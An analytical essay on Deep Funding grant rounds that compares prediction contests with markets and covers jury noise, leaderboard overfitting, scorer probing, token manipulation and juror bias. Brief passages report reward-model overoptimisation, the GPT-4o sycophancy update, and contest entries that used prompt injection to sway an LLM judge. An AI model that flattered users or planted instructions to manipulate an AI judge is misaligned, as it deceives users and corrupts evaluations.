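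Good contest entrants, like market traders, can't predict the jury's noise, so a contest also filters it out when entrants predict the average answer. But a contest selects one winner, who may have matched the final answers partly by luck. A market combines the estimates of many traders, although those with more money have more influence.

### What the trial's market results show

The trial's organisers funded an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and sets prices by a formula, raising a token's price when people buy it. The market maker lost about $6,000 of the organisers' money, while half of the ten subsidised model builders made a profit.

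The organisers took these results as good news, but a subsidised market makes it easier for traders to profit. Traders win money from one another and from the market maker, whose loss here gave them a combined gain of about $6,000 before fees. Some would probably have made money even if none had a very good model.

The loss suggests that trading improved the prices. A market maker tends to lose money when traders buy tokens that turn out to be worth more than they cost, which happens when trading moves prices towards the jury's weights. The operators describe the $6,000 as the cost of the information, which assumes that prices ended closer to the jury's weights than they started. But the loss doesn't show how close the final prices were, or whether they were better than the contest winner's weights. Both predict the same jury on the same 45 repositories, so the organisers could check by scoring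 the closing prices on the contest's held-out comparisons.

The terms of the subsidy may also encourage reckless bets. In GG24, traders who receive trading credit keep any profit, and if they lose, they return only what is left. A trader who bets $200 of credit on an even chance of doubling it or losing it all gains $200 half the time and loses nothing of their own otherwise, for an average profit of $100. The same bet with their own money would have an average profit of zero, so the credit gives even someone with no useful information a reason to bet. The organisers limit the credit to people who have performed well, which should reduce the problem.

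### Early traders and liquidity

Profit in a market depends on timing as well as accuracy. Suppose a token starts at 5 cents and will eventually pay out 15.7 cents. The first trader has a crude model and buys until the price reaches 12 cents, paying about 8.5 cents per token on average. A second trader has a perfect model and buys from 12 up to 15.7 cents, paying about 13.9 cents on average. The first trader earns about 7 cents per token and the second earns less than 2.

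This is reasonable if the aim is to reward people for improving the price, since the first trader moved it further. But it makes trading profits a poor way to rank models, which matters to a funder who wants to reuse the best model, as GG24's operators did when they used the winning model from the trial contest to choose candidates. A contest treats early and late entries equally, though a late entrant may have more data.

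The amount of liquidity also affects who gets the money. The operators admit that if they put in too much, prices hardly move, and if they put in too little, prices swing wildly. The simplest kind of market maker holds a reserve of dollars and a reserve of tokens, and keeps the product of the two constant. A purchase of d dollars from a pool with y dollars then multiplies the price by (1 + d/y)². Suppose that go-ethereum's price is 3.1 cents and a trader spends $100 on it:

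| Dollars in the pool | New price | Change in go-ethereum's share of $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12.4 cents | +$32,550 |
| $1,000 | 3.75 cents | +$2,280 |
| $10,000 | 3.16 cents | +$220 |

The trader has the same opinion and spends the same amount in each row. GG24 uses a more complicated formula, and its other prices would adjust, so these exact figures don't apply to it. Traders with unlimited money would correct the price however large the pool was. But GG24's model builders had placed only about $1,500 in trades by the time of the update, or about $15 per repository if all of it went to the main market.

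The operators took the starting prices from the trial's winning model, and with so little trading, the market may have mostly preserved that model's estimates. The highest price, for a development tool called Foundry, was 3.3 cents, only about three times an equal share among 98 repositories. In duemelin's fit to the trial jury's answers, the top repository received about 7.5 times an equal share.

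The operators suggest trying a market maker based on a liquidity-sensitive logarithmic market scoring rule. Its prices move easily when there has been little trading and become more stable as volume grows. This would make the organisers' initial deposit less important, but a few early traders could still have a large effect.

### When a contest or a market is better

Entrants in a contest have to submit weights for every repository, including those they know nothing about. A market lets someone who understands only cryptography libraries trade only on those. It also lets people correct prices as projects change, whereas a contest's weights stay fixed until the organisers hold another contest. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta add that a market removes the incentive to submit many entries in the hope that one scores well by chance, since each bet costs money.

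A contest needs less capital than a market and is open to people who can't afford to bet. One of the trial's reviewers objected to giving away money by market alone, because a project could spend money to raise its own price. A contest avoids that problem, since entrants can't buy a better score. A contest isn't necessarily cheaper, though. The GG24 operators set aside $25,000 for Pond to run the contest, about four times what the trial's market lost, although that loss excludes the cost of trading subsidies.

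A contest and a market also divide the money differently when people are uncertain. Suppose everyone agrees that the jury will give a repository either 1%, with a probability of 60%, or 10%, with a probability of 40%. A contest entrant who wants the smallest expected absolute error should predict the median, 1%. If the contest instead scores squared error in logarithms, the best prediction is about 2.5%. In a market, the repository's token would pay 4.6 cents on average, so well-informed traders would price it at that. Before the weights are adjusted to sum to 1, the repository would get $3,500 under absolute error, about $8,800 under squared logarithmic error and $16,100 under the market. Beliefs about the jury are the same in all three cases, so a funder who chooses a scoring rule or a market is also choosing how to treat projects that divide opinion.

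Entrants in GG24's contest and traders in its market are both predicting the jury's answers, but the evidence so far doesn't allow a fair comparison. Copying the main market's prices gave Ash a public error of 0.39, which misallocates about a fifth of the money. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant named Momin found that the originality market's prices differed greatly from the jury's published scores, and used the prices only to break ties. Another entrant's error on originality was 0.219 with a blend that included market prices, and 0.152 after 22 versions of a model based on software categories. But that entrant could use the public leaderboard to decide what to change, and the traders had made few bets. A fair test would score the market's closing prices and the contest entries on the same final jury answers.

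## Overfitting: when the winner has learned the noise

Organisers can score contest entries and market prices only against the answers jurors gave, and part of every answer is noise. A juror may have misread a summary, or may hold a view that few other experts share. With a few hundred answers and dozens of entries, a model can win by fitting this noise.

### The most a model can get right

Disagreement among jurors limits how accurate any model can be. If each juror independently takes the majority's side with probability p, as assumed earlier, two jurors agree at a rate a, where

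p² + (1 − p)² = a, so p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The trial's 63% agreement on direct dependencies gives p = 75.5%, and the 89% agreement on the more varied software gives p = 94%. A model that gives every juror the same answer can't match a single juror more often than p, a limit called the noise ceiling.

The ceiling is uncertain because the 63% agreement rate comes from only 60 pairs. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 51% to 74%, which corresponds to a ceiling between 57% and 85%. Organisers who measure a model's accuracy at 65% therefore can't tell whether a much better model is possible.

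The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose that jurors are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the other 74%. Two jurors still agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5), but the best possible model now matches a juror only 63% of the time. Real pairs fall between these extremes, so a 63% agreement rate implies a ceiling between 63% and 75.5%. For the more varied software, the range is 89% to 94%.

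### What 200 comparisons can tell apart

Even a model well below the ceiling can look like the best one if the test is small. Suppose two models predict the winners of n held-out comparisons. They are both right or both wrong on most of these, so only the fraction d on which exactly one is right can separate them. If one model leads by δ, the standard error of its lead is

√((d − δ²) / n).

With 200 comparisons and d = 20%, exactly one of the two models is right on 40 of them. A 3-point lead means the leader won 23 of those 40 and lost 17. The standard error of the lead is about 3.2 points, which is larger than the lead itself. Two equally good models would be at least this far apart about 43% of the time. The organisers would need about 885 held-out comparisons for a 3-point lead to be two standard errors, which is more than the trial's jury made in total.

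*Deep Funding* describes an earlier leaderboard that ranked entries on 500 spot checks by the jury. With that many checks, the same lead would have been one and a half standard errors.

These figures treat every answer as independent, which is optimistic when each juror gives several. Suppose 45 jurors gave the trial's 221 final answers, about five each, and answers from the same juror had a correlation of 0.1 in which model they favoured. The 221 answers would then be worth about 160 independent ones.

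### The luckiest of 30 entries

The problem grows when organisers compare many entries and take the top one. Suppose 30 entries all have a true accuracy of 65% and make independent errors. On 200 comparisons, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.4 points. The highest of the 30 measurements is on average about two standard errors above the truth, so the luckiest entry would appear to be about 72% accurate, which is not far below the noise ceiling.

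Entries in a real contest are not independent, because entrants train on the same comparisons and look up the same GitHub facts. When an odd answer makes all of them wrong, none gains an advantage. If their errors were independent, two entries that are each 65% accurate would differ in correctness on 45.5% of comparisons. If they differ on only 20%, the luckiest entry's advantage is multiplied by √(20/45.5), which reduces it to about 4.6 points.

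| Held-out comparisons | Standard error of a 3-point lead | Luckiest of 30, independent errors | Luckiest of 30, differing on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 points | +6.9 points | +4.6 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | +4.4 points | +2.9 points |
| 885 | 1.5 points | +3.3 points | +2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | +1.0 points | +0.6 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The 62% comes from essentially the same formula that links jurors' agreement to the noise ceiling. This much similarity would cut the luckiest model's advantage by a little over a third. Nobody has published the rate of agreement between Deep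 Funding's entries, but the organisers have all the files and could calculate it.

Choosing the luckiest of 30 equally good entries only inflates the winning score, but when entries differ in quality, a worse one can beat a better one. Suppose one entry is truly 65% accurate, the other 29 are 62% accurate, and any two differ on 20% of comparisons. The best entry will come first on a 200-comparison test only about 27% of the time, so the funder will usually pay out according to a model that is 3 points worse than the best one available. That may be tolerable, but the ranking gives the funder little reason to prefer the winner's weights to an average of the top ten entries.

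### What happened in the trial

Even a simple fit has a lower error on its own data than on new answers. Duemelin's least-squares fit estimated 44 free scores from 374 comparisons, with a mean squared error of 4.2 on those comparisons. Under the usual assumptions, a fit with k free numbers and n answers has an expected error of 1 − k/n times the jury's real scatter on its own data, and 1 + k/n times that scatter on new answers. The error on new comparisons should therefore be about 5.3, or 27% higher.

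More flexible models can overfit more easily. One entrant, kwachunling, used a graph neural network, which treats repositories as points and comparisons as links between them. In each of two steps, the network updates its description of a repository using the descriptions of the repositories that jurors compared it with. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, kwachunling reports placing in the provisional top ten but getting no points on the final leaderboard, and concludes that the model had overfitted.

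That explanation is plausible. The network had more than 1,000 adjustable numbers and only a few hundred comparisons to learn from. The published script ran 200 rounds of training and printed only the error on the training comparisons, so kwachunling couldn't have told from its output whether performance on new answers was getting worse. But kwachunling had submitted other methods before this one, so luck may have helped to put it in the top ten, and a single fall isn't enough to distinguish overfitting from luck.

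In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Farooq rejects graph neural networks for this reason. He argues that with only 98 repositories, a flexible model's predictions would vary too much with the particular data it was trained on, and that this would outweigh any gain in accuracy.

The team from Bhutan knowingly overfitted to the public leaderboard. They joined about five hours before the deadline, after the organisers had added the leaderboard's answers to the training data. They fitted their ridge regression to all the available data, including those answers, submitted it as a baseline, and reached first place on the public leaderboard. They were surprised that nobody else seemed to have tried this. A reviewer later wrote that the team "didn't achieve great results".

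Releasing the old answers was reasonable because it gave entrants more training data, but it was a mistake to keep displaying scores on those answers as if they still measured prediction. The same thing happened in GG24, where an entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* reduced the public error to 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ and attributed the rest to rounding in the published file. That score did not depend on the predictions that still required skill.

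The Bhutanese team also complained about how the organisers had divided the jury's answers. The organisers had promised an equal three-way split, so once they merged the training and public sets, entrants should have seen two-thirds of each juror's answers. Instead, the team found one juror with eight answers in the training data and two in the test data, and another whose answers were divided about evenly between the two.

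The first of these is not strong evidence of a problem. Ten answers can't be divided exactly two to one, and if the organisers had assigned each answer at random, at least eight of the ten would land in the training data about 30% of the time. The team wanted a documented procedure so that nobody would have to wonder about manipulation, which they did not allege.

An uneven split can still affect who wins, because a few jurors gave extreme multipliers. Suppose the answer that Solidity is 999 times as valuable as Remix fell into the final set of 221. Under the trial's squared-error rule, a model that put the ratio at 20 would score about 0.11 better than one that put it at 2, from this answer alone. Being off by a typical factor of 1.2 on every comparison worsens the score by only about 0.03. One juror's most extreme answer could therefore outweigh a real difference in accuracy across the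 whole test.

### Reusing the public leaderboard

Each score that a public leaderboard returns reveals a little about its hidden answers. Entrants who keep the changes that raise their score and undo the ones that lower it gradually fit their models to those answers without seeing them. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

An entrant can overfit a public leaderboard even with random guesses. Suppose the leaderboard scores each file on how many winners it predicts correctly in 200 comparisons, and an entrant submits 50 files of coin flips. About 25 of them will score above 50%, by an average of 2.8 percentage points. If the entrant then combines those 25 by majority vote, the new file will score about 61% on the public leaderboard but 50% on any new comparisons.

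Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that with k submissions and n hidden answers, this procedure inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(k/n). If an entrant instead fixes all k files before seeing any scores, the largest error grows only like √(log k / n). Submitting many files therefore becomes dangerous when the entrant chooses each new one in response to the last score.

Deep Funding's format limits overfitting because entrants submit one weight per repository and can't answer each comparison separately. But the trial's entrants still had 44 free numbers to adjust, which is a lot when the public leaderboard had only about 200 answers. By the same formula as for duemelin's fit, an entrant who had learned everything possible from the leaderboard would have a final error more than 50% higher than their public error.

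Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's best score so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, and the entrant learns only that the change was not a clear improvement. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. On a 200-comparison leaderboard with d = 20%, that is the same 3.2 points as before, so an entrant would see no new score until a submission got at least seven more comparisons right.

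In a test with 4,000 hidden answers, the majority-vote procedure greatly inflated scores on a leaderboard like that of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. On the Ladder, the score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder ranked them almost the same as the ordinary leaderboard did, so it did little harm to honest entrants.

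The Ladder's guarantee is much weaker for a small jury. The bound on its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of answers. With 200 answers and 100 submissions, the bound is about 37 percentage points before multiplying by an unstated constant. The guarantee also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden answers needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

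New answers are a better remedy where organisers can get them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and reusing the old one as validation data after each round. This suits Deep Funding, whose jurors answer over many months. The organisers could release each batch of answers for training when the next one is ready, and score the leaderboard only on the new batch.

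### Why most Kaggle contests avoid the problem

Overfitting has usually been small in larger contests. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle scores every submission on both a public and a private set of answers but reveals the private scores only at the end. If entrants had been fitting the public answers, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores levelled off. In most contests, the two rose together, even with up to 35,000 submissions. The best entries showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

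*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result a deep surprise, since the usual theory had predicted much worse. Similarity between models partly explains it. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, that entrants who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own models.

The exceptions look a lot like Deep Funding. Among the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Three had only 300 to 500 test examples. A fourth had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from seven people, and the organisers put different people in the public and private sets. The fifth was a robotics contest that also lacked a random split. Roelofs and colleagues traced similar gaps in other contests to test sets built from 10 or 58 people.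 They don't count the contests with tiny test sets as proof of adaptive overfitting, because scores on small test sets are noisy whether or not anyone reuses them.

Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. The trial's final ranking used 221, about 45 times fewer, from a few dozen jurors. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) also finds little cause for concern about models built without querying the test set, because the error in their scores shrinks with the square root of the test's size and machine-learning tests usually have at least 10,000 examples. The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues covered only contests to sort things into categories, and it leaves open whether overfitting is worse when entrants predict quantities, as they do in Deep Funding.

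A large test doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking at the top either. Blum and Hardt took the top ten submissions from the public leaderboard of the contest they replayed and compared the first with each of the other nine on 8,400 private answers. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from the first.

More recent work finds that overfitting during model selection is common but avoidable. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies searches that try many settings for a model and keep the one with the best validation score. Overtuning occurs when the search ends on settings that are worse on new data than ones it had already tried. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning. The elastic net, a close relative of ridge regression, was the least affected method, which fits the experience of the GG24 entrants who found that ridge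 beat boosting on 50 repositories.

AI agents may worsen the problem by making it easy to produce many entries. DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* reports that agents often overfit without detecting it. They create many versions of a model, then submit one that does very well on the training data but less well on the leaderboard. Under the earlier assumptions, the luckiest of 1,000 independent entries would look 11 points better than it is, compared with 7 for the luckiest of 30.

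### How an organiser can spot it

The public leader's score should be expected to fall on the final leaderboard even if nobody has overfitted, so a fall is the obvious sign of overfitting but doesn't prove it. The top entry of 30 has probably been lucky, and the luck won't carry over to new answers. In the 200-comparison example where entries differ on 20% of answers, the expected fall is 4.6 points.

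Organisers can learn more by scoring every submission on the final answers after the contest closes, as Kaggle does. An entrant makes their first submission without any feedback from the leaderboard, so the gap between its public and final scores gives a baseline. If later submissions keep scoring higher on the public answers but not on the final ones, the entrant has been fitting the leaderboard.

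To test whether chance could explain the gap between a submission's public and private scores, Roelofs and colleagues pool the public and private answers, keep the submission's mistakes fixed, and calculate how often a random split would give a gap at least as large as the real one. Deep Funding's organisers could do the same, but they should keep each juror's answers together when they redraw the split. Otherwise the test would treat hundreds of answers from a few jurors as independent. They could also recalculate the final ranking with one juror left out at a time. If removing a particular juror changes the winner, the original winner may have come first because it predicted that juror's answers well.

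Some signs appear while the contest is still open. An accuracy well above the noise ceiling suggests a model was fitted to the answers, or the organisers underestimated the ceiling. If a simple model fitted to published comparisons suddenly leads the leaderboard, those comparisons probably include the ones used for scoring.

Entrants can check their own work before submitting it. Limonada, another entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, added random noise to the fitted scores to simulate other juries, refitted the weights each time, and looked for rankings that stayed the same. An organiser could run the same test on the winning weights before paying anyone, to see which repositories' shares would stay similar under a different but equally qualified jury.

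## Gaming by contestants, candidates and organisers

Entrants can also fit the noise on purpose to win prizes. Projects stand to gain a larger share of the $350,000, and some organisers and jurors have ties to projects in the round.

### Contestants who study the scorer

The Omniacs team has written openly about gaming the contests. During the 2025 trial, the datasets, jurors, scoring functions and deadlines kept changing, and the team decided that the public leaderboard was the only stable guide. According to its summary in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, it gave up ordinary modelling and adjusted its weights to raise the public score. It still finished sixth on the final leaderboard. The organisers had drawn the public and final answers from the same jurors, which may be why some of what the team learned carried over.

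For GG24, the team let ChatGPT and Grok run the search. In the originality contest, the team submitted files of all zeros, all ones, all halves and alternating values, and used the results to work out the scoring formula.

Such files can reveal the hidden answers. Suppose a contest scores submissions by their average absolute error over 50 hidden originality figures. An entrant submits all zeros, then changes one repository's value to 1. If that repository's hidden figure is o, its error changes from o to 1 − o, so the average error changes by (1 − 2o)/50. If the average falls by 0.012, o must be 0.8. With 51 submissions, the entrant could learn all 50 figures without knowing anything about the software.

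Omniacs varied many entries at once and used regression to estimate their effects. The team reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that it reached a top score with a file that gave every repository 0.76. Under that file, 24% of every project's money would have gone to its dependencies, however much the project relied on them.

In the dependency contest, the public leaderboard covered only three of the 83 repositories. I-anasop notes in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that changing the values for the others had no effect on the score. This undermines the first condition in the teacher example, that model builders must not know which assignments she has marked. An entrant could change the values for half the repositories, see whether the score changes, and keep halving any group that affects it. About 20 submissions would be enough to find all three.

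In the main contest, Omniacs gave zero weight to about 29 of the 98 repositories, and its public error fell from 0.363 to 0.328. The team concluded that jurors penalise weight spread over minor projects. But the public error seems to have left out the 48 repositories without published jury weights. If these included some of the team's 29, the zeros for those had no effect on its public error. If the organisers had used the Omniacs file to divide the money, about 29 projects would have received none.

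### One entrant under several names

Where organisers limit submissions per account, a second account gives an entrant more feedback and another chance to win by luck. If 30 entries are equally good and their errors are independent, each has a 1 in 30 chance of winning. An entrant who submits ten different files under ten names against the same 29 rivals has a 10 in 39 chance, or 26%. One of the trial's reviewers writes in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that Omniacs had created dummy accounts, though the reviewer thought the accounts had not directly helped its scores.

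Removing such accounts may not remove the advantage. Zindi (2026), a site that hosts machine-learning contests, removed several accounts from a leaderboard and put them on probation. One entrant replied that these were only secondary accounts used for probing, and that the cheats' main accounts remained. Another suggested grouping accounts by device or internet address, which would also catch honest colleagues who share an office.

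Large companies have had a similar advantage on Chatbot Arena, the site that ranks chatbots by people's votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues report that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, and the scores differed by 17 points. If 27 equally good versions each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

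The Arena's operators replied that different versions of a model are not equally good, so a company that picks its highest-scoring version is partly picking a better model. They also said that any company could test models before release, and that they published scores only for models released to the public.

Collecting new votes for the chosen version would remove the luck and keep any real improvement, so the operators have a good argument if they do this. But their rule did not work for Llama 4. Meta had tuned a version for conversation that ranked near the top, but the public could not download that version. Even with new votes, private testing lets a company learn what Arena voters like, which may differ from what its customers need.

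### When a higher score means a worse result

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a score can rise while the thing it measures gets worse. Human opinions are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a chatbot for a small model's score, the proxy, and used the large model to measure the true score. Both scores rose at first. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, but the true score levelled off and then fell.

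The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, they found that the gain in true score roughly follows

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, α is how much the proxy helps at first, and β is how quickly it starts to mislead. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, keeping the best of 12 answers gains 0.63, the best of 100 gains 0.46, and the best of 1,000 gains 0.07.

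The true score falls when the highest proxy scores come from something harmful, such as flattery in a chatbot or zero weights for repositories that the scorer ignores. Ordinary noise would not usually cause this fall. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality and rarely extreme, the highest-scoring answer is still better than average, though not as good as its score implies. This is usually the case when picking a winner from 30 honest contest entries.

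More data delays the fall. In these experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. GG24 had 200 comparisons of its main repositories. Fitting weights to 98 repositories is easier than judging arbitrary text, so 2,000 is not a minimum for Deep Funding. It is still a reason to distrust a reward model trained only on the jury's comparisons.

This problem affected a commercial chatbot in 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests and user trials looked good, but some expert testers felt that the chatbot's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew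 it within days.

### Projects that want a larger share

Projects can try to raise the figures that a model uses. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* calls GitHub stars gameable and prefers download counts, although a simple program can inflate those too. A trial entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* also warns of artificial code changes.

Suppose a model makes weight grow with the square root of stars, as in the earlier regression example. A project with 500 stars and a weight of 0.2% would get $700. Another 1,500 stars would double that amount, so buying fake stars would be profitable if they cost less than about 47 cents each. Inflated figures could do more damage at the eligibility stage, where a model chose among the candidates before any juror compared them. GG24 also required a code change within the previous three months, which a project could meet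 with a trivial edit.

When a language model acts as judge, the text it reads can sway it, including text written by a candidate. In *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?*, tereka asked why some contest entries scored so high, one of them with 100% accuracy. The organisers blamed prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read.

Whether a project gains by splitting its code into several repositories depends on how strongly the weights reflect differences in importance. Suppose weights are proportional to true importance raised to the power γ. Splitting a small project into k equal parts then multiplies its total weight by k^(1−γ). If jurors understate differences and γ is 0.5, three parts together get 73% more weight than the original project. If γ is 1, splitting changes nothing. If jurors exaggerate differences and γ is 1.5, the project loses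 42% of its weight by splitting into three.

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta propose that anyone who adds a repository should post a bond and lose it if the repository doesn't rank in the top 128. This would discourage people from adding worthless fragments, but it would not stop a strong project from splitting into three parts that all make the top 128.

### Buying your own token

A project can also raise its market price by buying its own token. The operators argue in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that this makes the market more resilient, because the project's losses become other traders' profits. In their example, a project buys its UP token until the price implies 100% originality, which would leave nothing for its dependencies. If the jury then decides on 80%, the project loses up to 20 cents per token. The operators say that a project that invents donors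 risks only its reputation under quadratic funding, which divides a fund according to how many people donate and how much.

They are right that the project loses money on the tokens, but it may gain far more from the grant. Suppose the jury will give a repository 3%, and just before the organisers fix the shares, the project pushes its price from 3 cents to 4. The extra percentage point is worth $3,500. In the simple market maker described earlier, raising the price by a factor r in a pool with y dollars costs y(√r − 1). If the tokens then pay out at the original price, the project loses

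y(√r + 1/√r − 2).

The last column of the table shows how likely a review must be to make manipulation unprofitable, assuming a review always restores the correct weight.

| Dollars in the repository's pool | Project spends | Project loses on its tokens | Chance of review needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $155 | $21 | 99% |
| $10,000 | $1,547 | $207 | 94% |
| $50,000 | $7,735 | $1,036 | 70% |
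| $169,000 | $26,144 | $3,500 | 0% |

The trial's $44,000 of liquidity came to about $980 for each of its 45 repositories, which is close to the figure in the first row. GG24's market maker uses a different formula, but it would need far more liquidity for the project's loss to approach $3,500.

Other traders can push the price back down, but in the $1,000 pool they would make only about $21 by doing so, and the project could buy again. The project loses a cent on each token it buys at 4 cents, so other traders would have to sell it about 350,000 tokens at that price to wipe out its gain. GG24's model builders had traded about $1,500 by the time of the operators' update, enough to buy only about 50,000 tokens at 3 cents. Whoever trades last has the advantage, and Gasquez warns in *Deep Funding* that projects may find it worthwhile to buy at the last minute.

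The operators' claim therefore depends on reviews. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta expect the threat of a paid review to deter most manipulation. But a $3,500 distortion costs the other 97 repositories an average of about $36 each, so none of them has much reason to pay for a review. The organisers can also step in, because Gitcoin's *About This Round* allows an evaluator to override the market.

With a penalty, fewer reviews would be enough. If a project also lost its own 3%, worth $10,500, whenever a review caught it, a 25% chance of review would be enough even in the $1,000 pool. But a rival could then buy the project's token to get the project punished, so the organisers would need to know who had made the trade.

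Originality is easier to manipulate because a project loses money on its tokens only if the jury judges its repository. The jury had made 50 originality judgements at the time of the update, so they covered at most 51% of the 98 repositories.

### Organisers and jurors

Organisers can change the result without spending anything. In GG24, a committee of Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Devansh Mehta accepts or rejects jurors' comparisons based on the jurors' written reasons. The operators call the committee a stopgap, let it add members by a two-thirds vote, and have asked for advice on its design.

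All three members have ties to candidates. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, one of the three groups whose repositories made up the trial. Of the trial's 45 repositories, 44 entered GG24 without further checks. Mehta is one of the round's operators. The operators added Deep Funding's own repository by hand, explaining that they want the project to sustain itself through its own mechanism. An equal share of the pool would be about $3,600. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* cut the Deep Funding repository's starting weight by 10%, arguing that it was contest tooling and not Ethereum infrastructure.

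Choosing which answers count can change the weights considerably, though none of this is evidence of abuse. In the earlier example of ten jurors split six to four, rejecting two of the minority's answers for weak reasons would raise the least-squares ratio from 1.4 to 2.2. The operators list the percentage of answers accepted as one of their measures of success. Publishing the rejected answers too would let anyone refit the weights with them included.

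Jurors may also have money at stake. If a juror holds 10,000 Solidity tokens, each percentage point that Solidity gains is worth $100. An extreme answer like the trial's 999 could therefore be profitable for that juror, though Huber loss would limit its effect. Committee members would also have an advantage if they traded, because they know which answers will settle the market.

Organisers also influence the answers by deciding what jurors see first, such as the suggested weights that maintainers correct. I-anasop assumed that most jurors would change only a few of these weights, and based predictions of the jury mainly on them. But for the three repositories with published answers, the suggested weights misallocated about 17% of the money, so the maintainers had changed a good deal.

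Having several sets of weights also lets organisers pick the list closest to their preferences, which *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* presents as an advantage. Suppose three lists each give a project 2% on average, with independent errors of half a percentage point. An organiser who always picked the list that favoured the project most would give it about 2.4%. In a $1.5 million round like GG23, the project would receive about $6,300 more than it would at 2%.

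### Defences for each incentive

| Incentive | Defence | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants infer hidden answers | Show a new score only after a clear improvement, and score on new answers | Honest entrants get less feedback |
| Contestants enter under several names | Check identities before paying prizes, and score one final file per person | Friends can enter for one another |
| Contestants neglect items that don't affect the score | Change the scored items and keep them secret | The jury has to answer more questions |
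| Projects inflate stars or downloads | Have people check candidates near the cut-off | Experts have little time |
| Projects split their code | Judge closely related repositories together | Somebody decides which ones are related |
| Projects buy their own tokens | Average prices over several weeks, and review large changes | A small market is still cheap to move |
| Organisers or jurors favour a project | Bar them from trading and from judging projects they have ties to | Few experts have no ties |

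Averaging prices is simple and works well against last-minute trades. If the organisers used the average price over 30 days, a project that raised its price by one cent on the last day would gain about $117 instead of $3,500. The trade would be unprofitable in the $10,000 pool, where the project would lose $207 on its tokens, but still profitable in the $1,000 pool, where it would lose only $21.

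## Bias: whose judgement the model reproduces

A funding round can unfairly favour some projects even when its entrants and jurors are honest and its prices are well protected. A stand-in model predicts the judgements of the people who happened to answer, and its predictions also depend on the formula used to combine those answers and on the facts the model builder could find. Collecting more answers doesn't remove errors from these sources. If jurors overrate programming languages by a third on average, another thousand comparisons from the same people will only give a more precise estimate of the inflated weight.

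### Who is on the jury

GG24 invited anyone with an ENS name to join its jury, but most of the answers still came from people the organisers already knew. Niemerg writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the ENS login was one of the jurors' most common complaints. Some people had no ENS name, and others gave up because the first login was slow or failed. These problems probably put off casual visitors more than committed Ethereum developers. The committee also preferred strong written reasons, which favours jurors who write well.

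*Expert Predictions and Errors in Research Funding Decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) reports that reviewers' evaluations predicted how research turned out only if the reviewer knew the field well, but that experts also favoured their own field. A funder who excluded specialists to avoid favouritism would therefore lose the reviewers whose evaluations are predictive.

It is better to balance jurors across the kinds of project they work on. Suppose languages and network clients, the programs that run Ethereum, deserve equal shares, but every juror doubles the importance of the kind they work on. If half the jurors work on each, their errors cancel in a least-squares fit. If three-quarters work on clients, the average log-ratio in favour of clients is (0.75 − 0.25) × ln 2, or a ratio of 1.4. Out of $350,000, clients would get about $205,000 and languages about $145,000. Under Niemerg's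 proposal that every project supply a juror, the balance would depend on how many projects of each kind are in the round.

Some jurors also answer more questions than others. According to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the six busiest of 37 jurors made 28% of the 407 comparisons that Gasquez analysed. For 252 of the 321 pairs, only one juror gave an answer, so that person's opinion was the only direct evidence.

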